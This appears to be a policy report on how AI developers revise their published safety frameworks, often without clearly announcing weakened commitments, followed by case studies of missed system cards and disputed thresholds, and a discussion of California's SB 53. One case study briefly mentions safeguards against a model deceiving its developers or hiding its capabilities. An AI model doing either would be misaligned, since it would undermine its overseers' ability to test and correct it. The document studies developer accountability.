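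Zhu counts only material changes, which excludes rephrasing a promise at the same strength. If a company promises tests "including" three kinds of attack and later drops one, the change is material because the company had promised all three. Dropping one from a list introduced with "for example" is not a material change.

Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would know about each material change. A change is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction, *partially announced* if the account only points to the right kind of commitment, and *silent* if it doesn't do even that. Microsoft, for example, partially announced a change to its schedule for discussing improvements to its framework. It had promised to do this every six months, and changed that to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the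 update cadence", so a reader would know that the timetable had changed but not that reviews could now be half as frequent.

### One revision worked through

The study has two measures, which differ only in how they treat partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31%.

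Nobody could have missed the biggest change, since Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to hold back dangerous models.

Anthropic announced only part of a change to its rules on when it had to reassess a model. Under the old policy, one trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. In its announcement, Anthropic gave the timetable for its new risk reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

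In one of the unannounced changes, Anthropic removed its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. GovAI's researchers read the new policy and found that it no longer included nuclear and radiological risks, another change Anthropic had not explained.

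Zhu counts a change as announced even if Anthropic described it only in general terms. For example, the old policy included a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances if the company could not protect them. Anthropic did not mention this promise in its announcement, but Zhu counts its removal as announced because Anthropic said it was giving up commitments of that general kind.

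In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog at the back. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, in which the company calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the blog post. The entry for version 2.0, in October 2024, ran to well over a page and explained eleven groups of changes.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also published a more detailed post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Zhu does not count it because it gave Karnofsky's personal views, not Anthropic's. A reader who knew to look for it could therefore have learned more than these rates suggest.

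### What developers changed and what they announced

The table gives Zhu's results for each developer. The last column shows the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

| Developer and revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
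| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
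| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |
| All | | 480 | 64% | 30% | 75% |

The two overall rates leave out xAI because it published no account to check its changes against. If its 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to 71%. A ranking of developers by these rates would therefore leave out any company that publishes no account.

The 75% in the bottom corner is the share of materially changed existing commitments that developers weakened. They also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting these additions, just under half of the 480 material changes were weakenings. New commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, since a company might drop a firm promise to pause and add several promises to publish reports. Still, the 75% doesn't mean that the frameworks became weaker overall, let alone by three-quarters.

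The third version of Google DeepMind's framework shows how much a vague announcement can leave out. Under version 2.0, a model reached the first threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 says only "has been used" and replaces the figure and dates with "historical rates". Flynn and colleagues said they had "sharpened" this definition, among others, and Zhu classes the change as a partially announced weakening.

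The "2x" was the only indication of how much acceleration counted as substantial, though one could object that it came after "e.g." and that under Zhu's own rule an example isn't part of the commitment. The loss of the word "can" may matter even more. On a plain reading, a model able to double the pace of research no longer reaches the threshold until somebody has used it to do so.

Stelling and colleagues found other losses when they compared the same two versions. Google DeepMind had said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated" after further testing. In version 3.0 it said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Zhu counted 17 commitments that the revision weakened, none of which the company clearly announced.

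xAI's readers had even less to go on. In February 2025 the company committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August, as Stelling and colleagues report, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of what it published. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, which became "may notify". In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August document, the company wrote that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" its approach, but Zhu found no changelog, post or statement explaining any of its four revisions.

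A developer can weaken a commitment without weakening protection. Until June 2026, xAI required its models' rate of dishonest answers to stay below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. It then replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, which Zhu counts as a weakening. But the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already dismissed the company's thresholds as "near-meaningless", since a model could meet them without being safe. The change probably reduced safety very little, though it removed a number that outsiders could check.

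### Redlines, lists and prose

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and published redlines for five of those revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Because a redline marks every edit, Zhu gives those five revisions a strict rate of zero without tracing them. Zhu tested this by tracing one of them, the April 2026 revision from version 3.0 to 3.1.

Anthropic's website had mentioned only two clarifications prompted by readers and "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity." Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, four of them weakenings and one an addition. The redline marked all five, but the website note and the changelog clearly disclosed only three. One of the other two changed the comparison that determines when an internal model belongs in a risk report. Rules of this sort govern when the public learns about a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

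The redline marked 15 passages, but six were trivial edits, such as the new date and version number, and readers had to work out which of the rest mattered. For two of the five changes, Anthropic never said whether the rule had become stricter or looser. A redline would have helped even less with version 3.0. When a company rewrites a whole document, the redline is mostly crossed-out old text and new text, and readers still have to compare the two policies themselves.

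When a developer rewrites its framework, a good list of changes is the better way to show readers what is different. The best entries give the old rule and the new one. Meta did this in one line of its 2026 changelog: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" This is a serious weakening, and the entry makes it clear. Zhu wants the law to require an entry like this for every material change.

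Lists in general did only slightly better than prose. The strict rate was 61% for the five revisions with lists and 70% for the three with prose. Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as "prose", and about one in eight produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of items in an account seems to matter more than its length. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but it had only three distinct items and left two-thirds of the changes without a clear announcement. Google DeepMind covered version 3.1 in 358 words and six items, and had the lowest strict rate of all. Across the eight revisions, the correlation between the strict rate and the number of items was −0.58, against −0.24 for the number of words. (A correlation of −1 would mean that more items always went with less silence.)

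Eight revisions are too few to be sure of this either. Microsoft also published six items and had the highest strict rate. An entry like "adjusting the update cadence" lengthens a list but gives the reader little information.

A long list of changes can also leave out an important one. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when it could not put the stronger safeguards in place at once. This change is not among the eleven items in the changelog, and Anthropic wrote there that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had some grounds for saying so, because it still promised to pause training in certain cases. But a reader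 would not have learned from the changelog that the original promise had become more flexible.

Readers may also learn different things about a revision depending on which of the company's accounts they read. In March 2025 Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In its website note about the same revision, it mentioned the commitment that replaced this promise but not the promise itself.

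### Files replaced under an old label

All these comparisons depend on a version label referring to the same text over time. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file's text but kept the old label or address. Most of the edits were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed broken words.

Meta's edits were more serious. It published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and by late March had replaced the text without changing the version number, so people quoting version 1.1 could correctly cite different requirements. The first text covered models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equalled the most advanced ones was no longer covered. It also changed the condition for withholding a model from release to refer to a "threat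 scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". These were the only two material changes Zhu found in the nine replaced files.

Zhu could detect the replacements because the Internet Archive had saved earlier copies. To make future checks easier, Zhu published a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that changes if the file does. Developers could publish these fingerprints themselves with almost no effort. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, also logs edits that companies did not announce.

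The changelog of Anthropic's separate compliance document lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the files, the first three were no longer on the website that hosts the document. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the old text, readers can't tell whether the tiers became stricter.

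### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with a first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 and changing one. In later checks, Claude models repeated the whole task three times, re-coded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a sample of 50. These checks are a good way to catch careless mistakes, but they would miss an error if all the models misread the rules in the same way.

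Another possible problem is that Claude models judged Anthropic, the company that makes them. Favouritism can't explain the main result, because the strict rate would be 66% instead of 64% without Anthropic's two revisions. But it could affect comparisons between companies, so Anthropic's lead of a few points over Meta may not mean much. Zhu has published the materials that human coders or another company's models would need to check for favouritism.

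The coders mostly agreed on whether a change was material and which way it went, but they agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

When choosing between announced, partially announced and silent, two additional Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between announced and partially announced.

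The strict rate depends on that line, but it varied little on the sample, where the two models' codes gave 52% and 55% and Zhu's gave 58%. The lenient rate has been less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved about 80 changes from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Both rates also depend on what counts as one change. If a company rewrites a section containing three commitments and describes the rewrite only in general terms, Zhu may record three changes that readers could not identify, where someone else would record one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A range of roughly half to two-thirds is therefore a fairer summary than 64%.

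Every change also counts equally. The end of Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models counts as one announced change, and a longer gap between Microsoft's policy discussions as one partially announced change. A company's strict rate can therefore be high even if it prominently announced its most important change, or low even if it hid that change.

The finding that developers announce weakenings less clearly than strengthenings has the weakest support. In the eight revisions with an account, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's statistical test gives a 2.2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance. But the test treats the 241 changes as independent, when many come from the same revision and the same few authors wrote each account.

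A simple way to account for the grouping is to count revisions instead of individual changes. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. If direction made no difference, each revision would be equally likely to lean either way, and the probability that at least seven would lean towards silent weakenings would be 9 ÷ 256, or about 3.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the seven were close. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and there were only four strengthenings. Four of the seven revisions had so few strengthenings that re-coding a single one as silent would reverse the revision's result. If one of these revisions did reverse, the probability would rise to about 14%.

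Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the gap narrows to 65% against 59%. Under the lenient measure, which ignores the disputed line between announced and partially announced, it almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. The pattern held when Zhu re-examined the codes and may well be real, but for now it is better established for Google DeepMind than for the industry.

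### Why silence does not show intent

Zhu defines silence only as something missing from the public record, and declines to conclude that developers hide their retreats from their commitments. People who write changelogs usually record what they meant to change. If they set out to make a policy more flexible, they may describe that aim without noticing that a dozen specific promises also changed.

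This explanation doesn't account for a difference between weakenings and strengthenings, if there really is one. Zhu thinks the difference fits better with the theory that organisations present their formal rules to outsiders in a favourable light. They can do this without anyone intending to deceive. Someone who has spent months designing a new kind of report may naturally write the announcement about the report instead of the clause it replaced.

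Developers also failed to clearly announce about half of the changes that strengthened their frameworks, although they had good reason to advertise them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that in April 2026 the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The company's short website note about version 3.1 did not mention this. A company carefully managing its image would be unlikely to leave out such a change, so haste or a wish to be brief probably explains many of the other omissions too.

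The published text can't show what a company does in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might simplify its public document while making its internal process stricter, or the reverse. Some changes may correct a promise that was badly designed. A reader who finds an unannounced weakening therefore has a good reason to ask the company about it. To show that anyone meant to hide it, the reader would need evidence from inside the company, such as an earlier draft of the changelog that mentioned the change.

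## Whether published commitments have held developers to their word

Since 2025, journalists, campaigners and legislators have repeatedly confronted AI developers with their own published promises. The developers usually gave an explanation. They changed their conduct less often, and mostly when they only had to publish a document they had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

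In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter requirements than the one below. It defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was sensible because a company that writes its next set of rules early can't tailor them to a model it is already eager to sell.

Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the current policy with the 2023 version and reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 as it had said it would.

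An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. But Anthropic's changelog dates the withdrawal to March 2025, more than five months after that revision. The company said there that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

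This explanation was easy to miss because Anthropic had left the withdrawal out of its website note. After publication, Obsolete added that a redline linked from the same page did discuss the change. Anthropic also told Obsolete that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that in 2023 the company had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the next level.

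Anthropic withdrew its promise 52 days before the release, so it did not technically break it. A reader of Obsolete suggested another technical defence, that Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without deciding that the model needed them. But the promise was made for the release of the first ASL-3 model, and by then it no longer applied. Anthropic never restored it, and in version 3.0 it stopped listing specific controls for future levels, calling such lists "overly rigid".

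The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could rewrite its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That requirement makes a hasty change less likely, but it did not ensure that ordinary readers would hear about this change.

The year before, in October 2024, Anthropic had itself reported four smaller lapses in following its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests the policy specified, left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design one set of tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

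Anthropic began tracking the missing techniques systematically, but it dealt with the other three lapses at least partly by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had a reasonable case for this, since the delay had given its staff time to produce better tests. Still, Anthropic assessed its own compliance and then relaxed a rule it had failed to meet, so it was not held to that rule.

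### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and several other companies promised the White House to publish reports, including safety test results, on significant new models. The promise covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies also promised to be open with the public about how they were carrying out their safety commitments. Neither promise included a deadline for publishing a system card.

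On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to customers on its most expensive subscription. It published the system card on 25 February. In it, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk and said it had done its safety testing before the launch. That may well be true, but customers had been able to use the model for 23 days before anyone outside the company could read the results.

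OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the site that system cards were the industry's main tool for being open about safety testing.

OpenAI's answer had some basis in the wording of the 2023 promise, which was about models that surpassed the industry's best. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, and it announced this decision only when a reporter asked. A month later it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1, on measures such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. The page was a real improvement, though much less detailed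 than a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Anyone could already use the model in early April, when TechCrunch asked about the missing card. A Google director said the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. On 16 April, Google published a short card that Obsolete called "light on details", and on 28 April it published a longer one.

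Four months later, sixty British legislators from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME, 2025). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

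Google had published both versions of the card well before the letter, which produced only a reply. Reporters' questions in April may have hastened the first card, but Google had already said it was coming. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025. By then it had also signed the European Union's code of practice, so the prompt publication can't be credited to the legislators alone.

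The three cases depend on the meaning of words the companies had left undefined, such as "frontier" and "experimental". A company that promises a system card "on or before the first day any customer can use the model" has much less room to argue about what it promised.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI did give a date. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft safety framework, eight pages long, and said it would release a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, so the revision mattered more than usual. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs unannounced policy changes, pointed out that 10 May had passed without one. TechCrunch spread the news three days later in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025).

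xAI published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late. Perhaps the publicity helped, although three months of delay after the complaint hardly suggests a company in a hurry. The finished document was also weaker in places than the draft, notably on outside testing, as Stelling and colleagues found. Someone who checked only whether the framework had appeared would have marked the promise as kept, if late.

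### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group read the framework as requiring a model rated High for cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do, as well as safeguards against misuse by customers. It found no sign in the system card that OpenAI had put the safeguards against misbehaviour in place.

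OpenAI disputed this reading. It had said in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work on its own over long periods, an ability it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

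The disagreement is about a real choice in how to manage risk. A model that can break into computers but loses track of long tasks is less likely to cause trouble on its own, so OpenAI's rule makes some sense. But OpenAI also wrote that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently over long periods, and that it relied on indirect signs. It was cautious because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but it didn't let its uncertainty about the model's independence hold up the release.

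The simplest remedy was to rewrite the ambiguous sentence, but seven months later, when Zhu collected the frameworks in September 2026, OpenAI's latest version was still the one from April 2025. Customers and regulators who wanted to know what the rule meant had to find OpenAI's interpretation in one model's system card.

### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research

Many researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the next round. Anthropic set a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

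On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy had a single threshold, based on the pace of progress. Anthropic then reworded that threshold twice.

| Version | What has to happen | Compared with |
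|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend "could" lead to more acceleration | The pace it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The same, but the trend "seems likely" to lead to more acceleration | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help |

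Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also counted the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply from year to year. In an example from the policy, developers use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, for ninefold progress. At double that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

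A hypothetical case shows the effect of the July change. Suppose that AI research without help from AI has slowed to fivefold progress a year, that its fastest sustained pace was ninefold, and that Anthropic now achieves thirtyfold with AI's help. The company would pass the threshold in version 3.1, which is 5 × 5 = 25-fold. It would fall far short under version 3.4, which also requires 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

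Anthropic explained this openly in its changelog. It did not want the threshold to cover a period in which AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the overall pace might then stay steady. This is a fair argument if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress. It is less reassuring to someone who worries about a company becoming dependent on AI for its research, because the company would be just as dependent at a steady pace.

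Anthropic's account of the April change was less consistent. On its website, it said the new definition did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog entry for the same revision, it wrote that the revision involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the website would have had no reason to check the changelog.

The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, the last day covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report. In that report, the company judged that it had not reached the threshold. Anthropic's table of contents shows that it listed the new wording among the policy changes, so it did not hide the coincidence. But because of the timing, a stricter test applied to the first report written under the revision.

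METR then checked that judgement, with far more access than it had when reviewing the report's section on misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold progress, compared with a threshold of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

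The result is so close that the choice of baseline could decide the matter, and readers can't examine that baseline themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. That sounds like the threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from more staff and chips.

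### What the share-offering filings disclosed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it described the threshold in its prospectus. It filed three versions of the prospectus within about two weeks, and Zinner compared them.

In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. In the second, on 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models. It also deleted its statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

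In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the third filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two documents are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress. As Zinner notes, this is sensible. A company that waited for a benchmark to show faster progress would always act late, because the research behind that progress would already be done.

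But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the material it had kept METR from publishing included forecasts for those models.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. News coverage grew only a week later, when the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy just before the share sale. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which an AI wrote from the newspaper's headline and introduction, repeated the story in Sweden.

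Anthropic's policy mostly calls for work the company already had under way, such as logging all important AI development and having AI search the logs for trouble. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a "binary trigger". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its protections match theirs.

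The new wording also leaves unclear whether Anthropic must get the full outside review it promised. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that "crosses the threshold". But Anthropic says that it has met the threshold through its pace of progress, and that its newest model has not met it. On a narrow reading, the company could have crossed the threshold without any of its models doing so, and the review would remain optional. On 10 November Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Version 3.4 was still current in early December, so Anthropic had not reworded the threshold again after declaring that it had met it.

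At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The threshold may have been part of the reason, but the order of events alone can't establish that, and the policy didn't require such a pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, accused Anthropic of racing towards the danger that the company itself warns about. The institute's post, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), promoted a public statement signed by Nobel laureates, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI, among others. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies. Anthony Aguirre, its president, wrote that the company's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs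 they are posted on".

The institute is right that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and removed the lower threshold for AI research, and Anthropic has restored neither. But Aguirre goes too far in concluding that the policy is worthless. The same policy committed Anthropic to the risk report, and METR used that report, which included a specific number, to challenge Anthropic's judgement.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The accusation fits the lost promise about ASL-4 much better than it fits version 3.0 or the July revision. Neither of those changes was quiet, since Anthropic announced version 3.0 at length and explained the July revision in a changelog and a redline.

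Two details of the campaign show how hard it is to keep up with changing documents. The institute's post quotes Anthropic as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but the company had told investors eight days earlier that it had done so, which means that even critics looking for damaging admissions had missed the strongest one. The post also quotes a sentence about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" from the joint statement, but that sentence does not appear in the text on the statement's own website. The institute did not explain the difference.

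### Who watches, and how

Outsiders found nearly all these problems by comparing two public texts, usually from the same developer. They compared a new policy with an old one or a system card with the framework behind it, or noticed that a model's release date had passed without a card. This takes more patience than expertise, and a few groups now do it regularly.

The Midas Project runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which monitors the web pages and documents where AI companies publish policies. It compares each page with an earlier copy and records the changes, so readers can see edits the company never announced. This works well for changes like Meta's unlabelled edits of early 2025, though readers still have to judge which changes matter.

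Someone has to keep a list of promises and due dates to catch a document that never appears, because a tracker of edits only covers documents that already exist. The Midas Project kept such a list in its Seoul Tracker, which followed the companies that had promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. This allowed the group to point out xAI's missed deadline quickly.

Scorecards are broader in scope but take longer to produce. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade the main developers in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The experts use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A low grade is easy for a journalist or an investor to understand, but it combines many judgements, and a company can't always tell which change would raise it. The institute also campaigns against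 some of the companies it grades. Using an independent panel helps, but a company with a bad grade can still easily dismiss it as biased.

None of these groups can see conduct that leaves no public trace. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not to assess the quality of the results. Staff can also report suspected breaches. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board and "may" tell the public, so outsiders could remain unaware of it.

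### How far the known cases can be trusted as a guide

These cases do not measure how often developers break their word. Kept promises attract little attention. Few people wrote about Anthropic reaching its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, but missing the date and saying nothing would have drawn a good deal of coverage. Breaches that nobody notices are also missing from the record, as the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was for eleven months.

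Suppose developers make 200 promises and break 20. Outsiders notice ten of the breaches, and someone writes about four of the promises that were kept. The public record then contains ten broken promises and four kept ones, a failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 10%. If developers had broken 60 promises and outsiders had still noticed only ten, the record could look the same.

The cases are more useful for learning what happens after someone complains, although they over-represent complaints strong enough to make the news. In the table, "conduct" means what a developer built, released or published, and a late document counts as a partial change. The fastest correction was Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5, which took two days.

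| Case | What outsiders compared | What followed | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on Fable 5, 2026 | System card and users' expectations | Apology; safeguard made visible, restriction kept | Yes |
| Deep Research, 2025 | Release date and missing system card | Card after 23 days | Partly; no evidence that complaints caused it |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Release date and missing system card | Explanation; some test results a month later | Partly |
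| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Release date and missing model card | Short card after 22 days, longer one after 34 | Partly, before the legislators' letter |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Promised date and calendar | Framework 102 days late, weaker in places | Partly |
| Anthropic's definition of ASL-4, 2025 | Policies of 2023 and 2025 | Explanation; promise not restored | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | System card and framework | Explanation; framework unchanged by September | No |
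| Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2026 | Policy versions, risk report and share filings | Threshold declared met; further reports promised | Not yet clear |

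## What the law requires developers to disclose

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Before then, a company that ignored its published promises usually risked little more than bad press. New York will follow in January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar rules. All three sets of rules deal mainly with documents, and none clearly requires a developer to tell the public when it changes a safeguard on a model already in use.

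### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, even if it is very capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

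AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website and comply with it. But the act sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects. For instance, a company must describe its approach to outside testing, and could probably satisfy that clause even if it planned very little testing.

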